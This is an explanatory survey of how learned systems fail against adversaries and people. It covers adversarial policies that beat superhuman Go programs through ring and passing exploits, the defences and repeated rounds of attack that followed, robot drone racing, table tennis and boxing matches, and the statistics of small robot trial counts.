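Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues warn that some of their terrains may be unrealistic or impossible to cross, but most of the original failures were avoidable. After they retrained Cassie's controller on a mixture of hand-made terrains and terrains found by search, its success rate on other terrains found by search rose from 74.3% to 95.7%. However, an episode counted as a success if the robot's body never hit anything, so a robot that got stuck could still pass.

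Zhang and colleagues also compared their two kinds of training on a real G1, with nobody attacking it. They tested each policy 20 times on each of five ordinary surfaces (slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass), the kind that random disturbances are meant to prepare a robot for. The policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts, and the one trained against the adversary succeeded in 90. The difference was largest on stairs, where the success rates were 45% and 85%. Some of the gain may have come from extra practice, because the adversarial training started from a policy that had already been trained.

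## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players, 2022 to 2025

The simulated runners and wrestlers that lost to adversarial policies were less capable than people. Go was a harder test for such attacks, because the best Go programs were far stronger than any human. These programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, so an easily found weakness should lose them games during training, and training should then remove it. Some idealised forms of this self-play provably lead to perfect play, which no opponent can exploit.

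Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether real self-play comes close enough to that ideal. They trained an opponent for KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. Amateurs could beat this opponent, but it won almost every game against KataGo.

### Why cycles should fade with skill

An opponent that beats a champion but loses to ordinary players creates a cycle. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that such cycles become rarer as skill increases in the games people enjoy.

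Czarnecki and colleagues expect a game's possible strategies to form a shape like a spinning top, where height is a strategy's strength and width is the number of strategies at that strength that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest among fairly weak strategies, where many styles counter one another, and narrows towards the top, where the result depends mostly on skill.

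"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that some games contain very long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose each player can send the other n bits of information through its choice of moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. A strategy can then use its early moves to encode a number that identifies it, and win or lose on purpose depending on the number its opponent encoded. Among 2^n such strategies, any pattern of wins and losses is possible, including a single cycle through all of them. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

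These strategies are very weak because players who use them aren't really trying to win. The narrowing at the top is a hypothesis that Czarnecki and colleagues supported with measurements from nine games. They also warned that a learning algorithm may produce highly exploitable strategies, as human victories over OpenAI Five had shown, and that cycles may cause more trouble for algorithms than for people.

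### Training an opponent for KataGo

For a given board position, KataGo's neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The program can play directly from these probabilities, or it can search first. A search explores possible continuations one position at a time, and each step is called a visit. More visits take more time but make the program stronger.

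Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, becomes superhuman at about 128 visits per move, and is much stronger than any person at 4,096. The estimates link KataGo to human players through a chain of other programs. They depend on the assumption that the chain has no cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The attack later gave reasons to doubt that assumption, but one link in the chain is direct evidence, since an older program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players.

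Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, used a similar attack on a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games. They first checked their method on two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where a computer can calculate the best possible opponent. The opponents they trained won between 86% and almost 100% of what the best possible opponent would win. In a larger poker game, their opponent reached only 69% against a policy that always calls. At Go, their opponent won 90% of games when the AlphaZero replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that the replica was somewhere between a top-300 player and slightly superhuman at 800 visits, so the result didn't settle whether clearly superhuman programs have the same problem.

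The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, as in the attack on the simulated runner, and learned only from its own moves. Its network was small and started from random settings. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it needed a copy of KataGo it could run, but no access to the numbers inside the network.

Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, because it would have learned little from losing every game to a strong one. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later to one with more search.

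### Passing too early

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and the one who controls more of it at the end wins. The game ends when the players pass one after the other. Human players then agree on which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The rules for computer play skip that step, so an area does not count for a player if enemy stones are left in it.

The first adversary took one corner and scattered doomed stones through the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and most of KataGo's area scored nothing. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of games this way. In a sample of 250 games it lost 247, and after its last move it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. Training this adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo.

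KataGo would have won under human rules, which can make the loss look like a technicality, but Wang and colleagues reply that it had trained under the computer rules and that they had switched off its optional features for playing people. The weakness was easy to fix. KataGo no longer lost this way when it used at least 32 visits. The researchers also wrote a rule that stopped it from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. However, passing is sometimes the best move, and another adversary learned to bring about positions where the rule prevented it.

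### A ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it won in a different way. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary places a small group that looks certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which usually decides the game.

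A person could easily save the ring. KataGo's network typically estimates that it is more than 99% likely to win until just before the capture, often one move before. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network counts a group's empty points by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the network might count the same points repeatedly as the information goes round, which would make the group look very safe. Wang and colleagues found that breaking a ring by changing a single stone sharply altered a few signals at one layer of the network. This suggests where the misjudgement shows up, but does not prove Wu's explanation.

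The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the patched KataGo and the other two are for the original. At 4,096 visits, the original did no better than the patched version, losing 97.3% of 1,000 games. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%. Even so, a program that searches 10 million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, should almost never lose to a weak player.

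More search made the attack less successful, but the researchers doubt that it can solve the problem. They took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, each at the last point where it could still have won, and let it search with 1 billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. A version trained with 7.6% as much won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training the adversary took much less computing power than building a rival to KataGo would, but far more than most people testing a program would use. Professionals and enthusiasts had been playing with KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either weakness.

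### Amateurs beat the opponent that beats KataGo

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the ring-building adversary as both black and white. The team then put the adversary on a public server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Using KataGo's network to predict people's moves may have weakened its play a little, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

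The adversary therefore won by exploiting KataGo, without being generally good at Go. It also completes a cycle of who beats whom that includes a superhuman program. Wang and colleagues present this as a challenge to the idea that such cycles fade as players become more skilled.

Cycles may still fade close to perfect play, but this result makes that idea much less reassuring, because beating every professional does not prove that a program is close to perfect play. Czarnecki and colleagues divide strategies into layers, so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. The adversary beats KataGo, the amateur beats the adversary, and KataGo beats the amateur, so all three must share a layer. This argument treats each result as certain, so it fits best when KataGo plays without search and loses every game to the adversary.

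### A person copies the strategy

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the rings without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on a public server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

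Other people have since used rings to beat several leading Go programs. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. A person could adapt the ring strategy to a new program much better than the adversary could, so the adversary's win rates underestimate how widespread the weakness is.

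### KataGo's defence and new attacks

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits. The adversary still won with rings, but in a slightly different part of the board.

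Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. Several of them had worked on the original attack. They used three definitions of robustness:

- Human robustness means that a program does not lose through blunders that a person would avoid.
- Training-compute robustness is the least computing power needed to train an opponent that beats the program at a given rate. Experiments can only find an upper limit, because a cheaper attack may exist.
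- Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program overcomes an attack when it gets more time to search.

The defended KataGo of December 2023 never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then continued training an adversary against it and raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had. They do not state how much search KataGo used in the games behind the 92%, but the adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, so the 92% was probably measured with less search.

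Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The attack was much less effective above about 1,000 visits.

In February 2024 Wu added both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which built larger, longer rings and won 75% of games against the May version at 4,096 visits.

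The table compares the four main ring attacks. One column gives the compute used for each new attack, in days on one V100 graphics chip, excluding the training of the adversary it started from. The next column includes that earlier training and gives the total as a share of the compute used to train KataGo.

| KataGo version | Cost of new attack | Total cost, share of KataGo's | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with more search |
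|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | 2,223 | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Tseng and colleagues calculated the 10% with a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost than the one behind the earlier figure of 14%.

Every attack on a defended version won less often than the attack on the undefended version, so the defence had some effect. But successive attacks did not steadily need more compute or win less often. The last needed the least compute and won more often than the two before it.

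Chance and differences in training explain part of this pattern. Wang and colleagues stopped training the May 2023 adversary because of a conference deadline, so more training would probably have raised its 47% win rate. The December 2023 adversary had a long training schedule but happened to settle on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve. At 65,536 visits, the May 2024 adversary won 35% of games against the December version, more than the adversary trained specifically for it, so the December version was no harder to attack than its row suggests. The amount of training listed for each attack is only an upper limit, since a luckier run might have needed less.

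The evidence is clearer on defenses against known attacks, which work well and take few resources. They do not reliably protect against new variations of those attacks, even when the difference looks minor to a person.

Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began to release in May 2024, because their software would have needed changes. Their results therefore don't show how well the 2025 and 2026 versions resist an attack trained against them. Wu has continued to add ring positions as players find them, so old attacks are a poor test of the current program.

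### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Gleave and colleagues had proposed repeated rounds of attack and retraining after a single round failed to protect the simulated runner. Tseng and colleagues tried nine rounds on the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, they first trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary. KataGo played 18% of its training games against that adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary until it was winning again or the round's budget ran out.

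The ninth defender beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but a new adversary trained against it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that adversary and its predecessors took 26% as much compute as training the defender, whose total includes KataGo's original training and the earlier rounds. The defender was also somewhat weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

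To test whether the defender had learned anything more general, the researchers trained two new adversaries that had played no part in the nine rounds, using 5% and 9% as much compute as the defender's training. They won 81% and 91% of games when the defender used 512 visits per move, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. These results are the best evidence that defence can make a program harder to beat, at least when it has time to search. The evidence is limited because adversary training is unpredictable. The original attack made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly began to work against deep search, so a stalled attack might still improve.

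Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks used 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, because a defender can only train against attacks that somebody has found.

### A different kind of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and gradually builds a view of the whole board. A ring is a large shape, so this design might explain the losses. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

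The new program was about as strong as the best humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals, and its weakness in a well-known difficult opening contributed to the loss. An adversary adapted to the program won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, again using rings. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. As training continued, the program became both stronger and more vulnerable to the original attack.

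The transformer's losses make it unlikely that convolutional networks alone are to blame. They are weak evidence of how much computing power an attack needs, because the adapted adversary used more than four times as much as the transformer, which had trained only briefly. A much deeper transformer might also do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that always plays an equal with the same habits may never have to learn to judge a ring correctly. This is plausible because the programs that lost to rings all learned in broadly the same way, but no experiment has yet compared self-play with another training method.

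### Blunders that a person would avoid

A program that loses in only one way may still be very skilled. Timbers and colleagues compare a chess program that plays very well but has a single exploitable flaw with one that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as possible, but the first is obviously the better player. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the flaw. By that measure, KataGo is much better than a program that always resigns, but weaker than its record against people suggests.

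Tseng and colleagues' test of human robustness is more specific. A program fails if an all-knowing observer could choose moments to hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill who, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The observer chooses the moments because the person would otherwise need to foresee the program's mistakes. The improvement must be deliberate to exclude luck, since a beginner who captures stones out of habit might escape a trap without having seen it.

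OpenAI Five's losses to its successor would count as failing this test only if a person could have taken over and won. All the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues examined fail it. An amateur could defeat the ring attack almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. The amateur could also avoid the attack that depends on a gift of two stones by not offering the gift.

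The test somewhat favors the person, because being asked to take over at a particular moment hints that something is wrong. The hint matters little for the rings, since the saving move is obvious to amateurs in ordinary play. It would matter more in a game where the danger is hard to spot.

Whether the flaw counts against KataGo's competence depends on the claim. KataGo is still far better than any human at ordinary Go, where rings are rare. But the claim that no human can beat it is false, because Pelrine did so repeatedly. Now that the strategy is published, a bot on a public server may also face people who build rings on purpose, and its old win rate doesn't predict how it will do against them.

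## Robots in matches against people and other robots, 2023 to 2026

Physical robots play few matches because each one needs a hall, an opponent and a machine that may break, whereas anyone with a good graphics card can play thousands of games against the Go program KataGo. The best-known racing drone flew 25 races against people. With so few matches, the reasons for a robot's losses are often more informative than its win rate.

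### Drones against champion pilots

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a course of gates, guided by live video from the drone. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) tested an autonomous racer called Swift against three champions in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Swift's policy first learned to fly in a simulator. The team recorded Swift on the real track, measured how far its flight and position estimates departed from the simulation, added those errors to the simulator and continued training. The pilots had a week to practise on the same track.

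Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its 15 wins in 25 races are consistent with a true win rate of about 39% to 79%. Swift also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time.

The drone Swift lost ten races to human pilots. It hit a gate in four, collided with the other drone in four, and was slower in only two. In hundreds of timed laps, Swift had been quicker on average and more consistent than the pilots, but it flew those laps alone, so they did not test whether it could avoid another drone.

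Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, whereas human pilots with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Kaufmann and colleagues think Swift may therefore have taken too much risk when ahead and too little when behind. They also note that Swift had not trained to recover from a crash, while a pilot can hit something at full speed and fly on if the drone still works, and that it relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change of lighting could make it fail. All 25 races took place on the track where the team had collected its data, so they give little evidence of how Swift would fly in another hall.

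At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers supplied the drones and banned the kind of motion-capture cameras that had helped to prepare Swift. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, a single-camera drone from Delft University of Technology that beat three world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, and the pilots it raced recorded no finishing time. Neither side recorded one in the final. The fastest finish by any pilot in the tournament was 19.14 seconds, so the drone was clearly quicker. But a drone with an even chance in each race would win three in a row one time in eight.

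The Delft team had trained six controllers, some faster and some safer. The slowest completed 38 of 43 flights (88%), while the one that won the time trial completed five of seven. Both of its crashes happened when the accelerations exceeded what the drone's sensor could measure. The team then replaced the faulty readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and the remaining three flights, which used this correction, all succeeded. That could easily be luck, since two crashes occurring at random in seven flights would both be among the four uncorrected ones 29% of the time. The sensor log of a crash is better evidence. When the researchers used it to recalculate the drone's path, only the corrected method showed the drone heading into the gate.

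In simulation, all six controllers completed roughly 90% of flights, but simulated crash rates predicted real ones poorly because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the drone's vision. The Delft drone also had no means of detecting other aircraft, a weakness that appeared only when it flew with them. In a race between four autonomous drones, it took off first, came up behind slower drones to lap them, and flew into one.

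In January 2026, an autonomous drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, lost a best-of-nine final to the human pilot Minchan Kim. The team had flown the fastest lap of that year's championship, 12.032 seconds, according to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes Kim waiting for the drone to make a mistake. An Arabic report in Khaleej Times adds that he often let it lead early on and concentrated on flying cleanly. With the score at four wins each, the drone clipped a gate in the last race and could not recover (DroneDJ, 2026). Kaufmann and colleagues had described the same weakness in Swift.

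Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told Khaleej Times that Kim could keep flying after a crash, but their drone could not. She said that unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from a nearby drone could also make it lose control. The 5–4 score does little to settle who was better, but Kim's tactics exploited the drone's weaknesses within nine races. Racing in a group was harder still. In a four-drone race the same day, two drones hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course and one finished. *On Your Own* (2025), a paper on autonomous racing, lists safely managing races that mix people and robots among the field's open problems.

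### Table tennis at several levels

"Human level" can mean the level of anyone from a beginner to an Olympic medallist. *Diff-Muscle* (2026) uses the term for Google DeepMind's table tennis arm, in which one policy chooses between several learned strokes. Such a claim means little unless the reader knows which people the robot was compared with, as tests of Sony AI's robot Ace show.

In April 2025, Ace played five elite amateurs and two professionals under official rules with licensed umpires, according to Sony AI. Science Japan reports that the amateurs had each played for more than ten years and trained about 20 hours a week. Ace won three of its five matches and seven of 13 games against them. It lost both matches against the professionals but won one game, according to Gizmodo. Reporting only the combined result of three wins in seven matches would have hidden the difference between the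 two groups.

One of the players who beat Ace had noticed that it struggled with balls without spin, according to Boing Boing's *Sony's table tennis robot beat a pro player she couldn't read*. Yet Ace could consistently return balls with heavy spin, which people find hard. A tester who focused on the shots people find hardest would have missed this weakness.

Ace won one of two matches against professionals in December 2025. In the spring of 2026 it played nine professionals and beat eight, including Miu Hirano, once ranked fifth in the world, according to *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026). Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) counts seven wins, possibly because it includes only ranked professionals. Eight wins in nine show that Ace can beat professionals, but they are compatible with a true win rate as low as 52% against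 players of this kind.

For safety, the matches departed from the official rules in two ways. Players could not cross to the opponent's side of the court, and the two sides did not change ends. The background behind Ace's opponent therefore stayed the same throughout a match, which matters because Ace depends on cameras.

Humanoid players are at an earlier stage. In *HITTER* (2025), two Unitree G1 robots sustained a game against each other, but a person had to start every rally because neither could serve. Both robots also used the same policy, so the game did not test it against an unfamiliar opponent. *From Hitter to Player* (2026) addresses competitive play by separating strategy from stroke execution.

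### A boxing robot and its eight opponents

Boxing has more in common with the simulated wrestling of 2017, because each robot tries to make the other fall. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated G1 robots to box. A robot loses the bout as soon as any part of it other than its feet touches the ground.

Training had three stages. The researchers first used motion capture to record about 14 minutes of professional boxers' movements in 46 clips, then doubled the material by mirroring it. A policy learned to reproduce these movements with the robot's 29 joints.

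The second stage compressed this policy's behavior into codes of 32 numbers each. A network called the decoder takes a code and the current state of the robot's body, and returns a target position for every joint. A boxing policy then only has to choose codes. Random joint commands usually make a humanoid fall over, but the decoder turns its input into movement close to a boxer's.

The third stage taught the robot to fight. It first learned to approach and punch an opponent that stood still, with an extra reward for moving like the recorded boxers. Two agents then trained against each other by neural fictitious self-play, in which each agent has two policies. One learns by reinforcement learning to beat the opponent. The other, the average policy, learns to imitate the choices the first has made throughout training, and it becomes the finished boxer. Each agent stores up to a million of these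 choices. After that, the nth choice replaces a random stored one with probability 1,000,000/n, so early and late choices are equally likely to be stored.

The paper gives contradictory figures for how often the agents used each policy in training. The agents use the average policy 10% of the time in the paper's formula but 90% of the time in its step-by-step algorithm. This share determines how much practice each agent had against its rival's earlier behavior.

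Yin and colleagues then ran a cross-play tournament in simulation, with 20 rounds of 4,096 bouts for every pairing. The table shows how often RoboStriker won.

| Opponent | How it trained | RoboStriker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | Against random past versions of its rival | 68.5% |
| Naive self-play | Against the latest version of its rival | 76.2% |
| No style reward | Like RoboStriker, but with no reward for moving like a boxer | 82.4% |
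| Fixed opponent | Against one opponent that never changed | 84.5% |
| Joint control with style reward | Self-play, choosing joint positions directly | 92.5% |
| Stationary target | Warm-up only | 95.4% |
| No warm-up | Self-play from scratch | 98.5% |
| Joint control | Self-play, choosing joint positions directly | 100% |

Yin and colleagues built these opponents, which are baselines and reduced versions of the system, to find out which parts of their method help. The table works well for that purpose. The 92.5%, for example, shows that the style reward alone cannot explain RoboStriker's advantage. A robot may also win more because its opponent balances poorly than because it boxes well. The joint-control agent scored 0.418 on a measure of staying upright, against 0.942 for RoboStriker.

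With almost 82,000 bouts per pairing, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, but it accounts only for chance in the bouts, not in training. An earlier version of *RoboStriker* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same win rates to two decimal places but describes them as averages over 20 bouts. Without draws, win rates over 20 bouts can only be multiples of 5%, so the later description is more plausible.

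None of the eight opponents trained against the finished RoboStriker. If there were no draws, all nine agents can be ranked so that each beats everyone below it, which means the full tournament contains no cycles. One would expect this from agents that all trained to box well in general, so it is less reassuring than it looks. In AlphaStar's league, nearly all the cycles involved exploiters, and this tournament had no exploiters.

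The researchers do offer a theoretical reason to expect a robust boxer. They argue that the training approaches an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. The proof sketch in the earlier version bounds this amount after T rounds by

ε = C·log T / T + (1/T)·Σ (e₁ + e₂)

C is a constant, and e₁ and e₂ measure how far each player's choice in a round fell short of the best possible reply. The first term approaches zero as training continues. The second is the average error of the replies, which shrinks only if the learning algorithm finds nearly perfect ones. The researchers assume a limit on that error but don't measure it.

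The proof does not fully apply to the robot, for two more reasons. It covers only opponents that move using the same 32-number codes, so an opponent that controlled its joints directly could do things outside the proof's scope. It also applies to the whole mixture of past choices, but the average policy learns by minimising squared error, which pulls it towards the middle of that mixture. If half the best replies were dodges to the left and half were dodges to the right, the policy would tend to learn to stay in place.

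The researchers also tested their policies on two physical G1 robots. Motion-capture cameras tracked a marker on each robot's pelvis to supply their relative positions, so the robots did not have to find each other with their own sensors. The robots boxed stably enough to make contact. The paper does not report the number of bouts, a win rate or a count of falls, and it reports no physical opponent trained in a different way. The trial is evidence that the movements transfer to hardware, but every figure about competitive skill comes from the simulator.

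### The fastest sprint and the stretchers

The 8.86-second sprint at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 was the record for one day. The Associated Press's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reported that the same model, Tiangong Ultra, won the final in 8.64 seconds. The human world record is 9.58 seconds. Several runners, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish line, and sparks flew from some of them. Staff carried almost all of the runners away on stretchers.

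Failed attempts don't undo a record, but they do lower a success rate, which also depends on what counts as success. Tiangong Ultra repeatedly crossed the line faster than Usain Bolt, but its success rate would be far lower if success also required stopping without help. The race did not reward stopping, and Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint* explains that the makers designed the robot specifically for track events. Crashing into the barrier was therefore not a failure at the task they had set.

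The crashes show that the sprint time isn't evidence of how well a robot would do other work. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) suggests asking how long a robot can work before somebody has to step in, which testers could time at any competition. Results from the Games also need a note on whether a person was controlling each robot, because Huawei, the organisers' technology partner, told SBS only that more than 40% of events required full autonomy.

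### Choosing a panel of opponents

RoboStriker's average over its eight opponents is 87%, and adding more weak boxers would raise it. The set of opponents therefore needs to be fixed before the matches, and the result against each one needs to be published. The lowest of these results deserves the most attention.

The panel of opponents should cover several skill levels, including low ones, since KataGo lost to an adversary that novices could beat. This takes little extra work in simulation, because developers can save weaker versions of a policy during training. Testing against people requires recruitment and supervision. Ace's test in April 2025 required seven serious players and licensed umpires, but covered only two skill levels.

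Opponents with unfamiliar styles have to come from outside the project. RoboStriker's opponents had the same body and simulator as RoboStriker, and most had the same repertoire of movements. A developer can add some variety by training more opponents, with one additional run for each. This takes little computing power for a system like RoboStriker, which trained on a single consumer graphics card. Competitions provide more variety because each team builds its system separately, but they are expensive to stage. The Abu Dhabi championship offered $600,000 in prizes in 2026.

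People also need repeat matches to find a weakness and exploit it. During the series, the developers should leave the policy unchanged and let the players study recordings. They should report early and late matches separately, because a falling win rate is a warning even if the total looks good. Swift's three opponents flew more than 1,100 timed laps during their week at the track, then raced Swift seven to nine times each. That may be far too few races, given that people needed 460 public games to beat OpenAI Five for the first time. But 460 races would take more than seven weeks at nine a day.

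Finally, the panel needs an adversary trained only to beat the finished policy. The computation required varies widely. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries for the simulated wrestlers each took about eight hours to train on four processor cores, while the ring-building Go adversary took 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. For a humanoid boxer, a fair adversary would have the same body, obey the same rules and choose its own joint movements. Training it in the simulator would risk no hardware, but it might learn to exploit the simulator's errors instead of the boxer's. A few bouts between real robots could show whether it had, though they would involve some falls. If the adversary fails, its developers should publish how long they trained it.

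## Counting trials and changing the scene, 2024 to 2026

RoboStriker's simulated tournament had almost 82,000 bouts per pairing, but no laboratory can repeat a physical chore that often. Somebody has to reset the table after every attempt, so researchers usually judge a robot arm on a few dozen trials or fewer. They also tend to test it with the same table and objects used in training. A high success rate may therefore be partly due to luck, and it may not hold if the scene changes slightly.

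### Deciding what counts as a success

Researchers often publish a success rate without saying how many trials it came from or what they counted as a success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed practices to change this, including writing a detailed definition of success before testing and having someone other than its writer judge the trials. When three of these researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and knock over the cup while putting it down, two called the trial a failure and one called it a success.

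They also recommend recording the starting conditions and using the same ones for every policy. They compared two policies for folding a shirt with two robot arms, running each policy five times from each of five starting positions. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from another, so a tester who happened to give one policy more of the easy positions would have seen a large difference that did not exist.

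Matching the conditions also revealed an unintended change. After the laboratory was reorganised, the researchers retested the 72% policy from four of the same positions. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from those positions, but now it failed all eight. If the reorganisation had made no difference, all eight new trials would have failed by chance only about once in 500 times. The researchers suspect a change in the surroundings but do not say which one.

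Lighting and camera positions drift in any laboratory, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise testing competing policies in a single session, alternating between them without telling the evaluator which is which. If one policy is tested on Monday and the other on Friday, a difference in their results may come from changes in lighting or camera position.

A success rate also gives little information about what went wrong. In a pancake task, one policy completed only 4 of 23 trials. The researchers' records of each stage showed that it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 trials, but then failed to lift the pancake in 18. In another task, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the second in 14 of 20. Six of the first policy's seven failures were failed grasps or drops. The second policy always picked up the bar, but in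 all six of its failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar down elsewhere. These policies need different repairs, and a household might much prefer one to the other.

### How much ten trials can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 9 of 10 trials. Its true success rate, the share it would achieve over endless trials under the same conditions, could be well above or below 90%. An exact 95% confidence interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every true rate that would not make the result too surprising. The lower end is the rate p at which nine or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

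10·p⁹·(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025

If a robot succeeds in nine of ten trials, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 55.5%. The upper end is the rate p at which nine or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025 and p = 99.7%. Nine successes in ten are therefore compatible with a robot that fails almost half the time and with one that hardly ever fails.

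| Successes | Trials | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 18 | 20 | 68.3% to 98.8% |
| 45 | 50 | 78.2% to 96.7% |
| 90 | 100 | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.8% |

Running ten times as many trials makes the interval only three to four times narrower. Some researchers use the Wilson interval, which tends to be narrower than the exact one. For 9 successes in 10 trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a Wilson interval of 60% to 98%. The exact method guarantees that at least 95% of its intervals contain the true success rate, while the Wilson method comes close to 95% on average.

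A common shortcut for calculating a confidence interval is to add and subtract the same margin from the observed success rate. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts this margin at about 30 points for ten trials at a 50% success rate and 19 points at 90%, which would place the upper limit at an impossible 109%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends the exact or Wilson interval instead when the rate is near 0 or 100%. *RoboLab* also recommends running at least 100 episodes of a task before drawing conclusions about it, and this advice does not depend on the shortcut.

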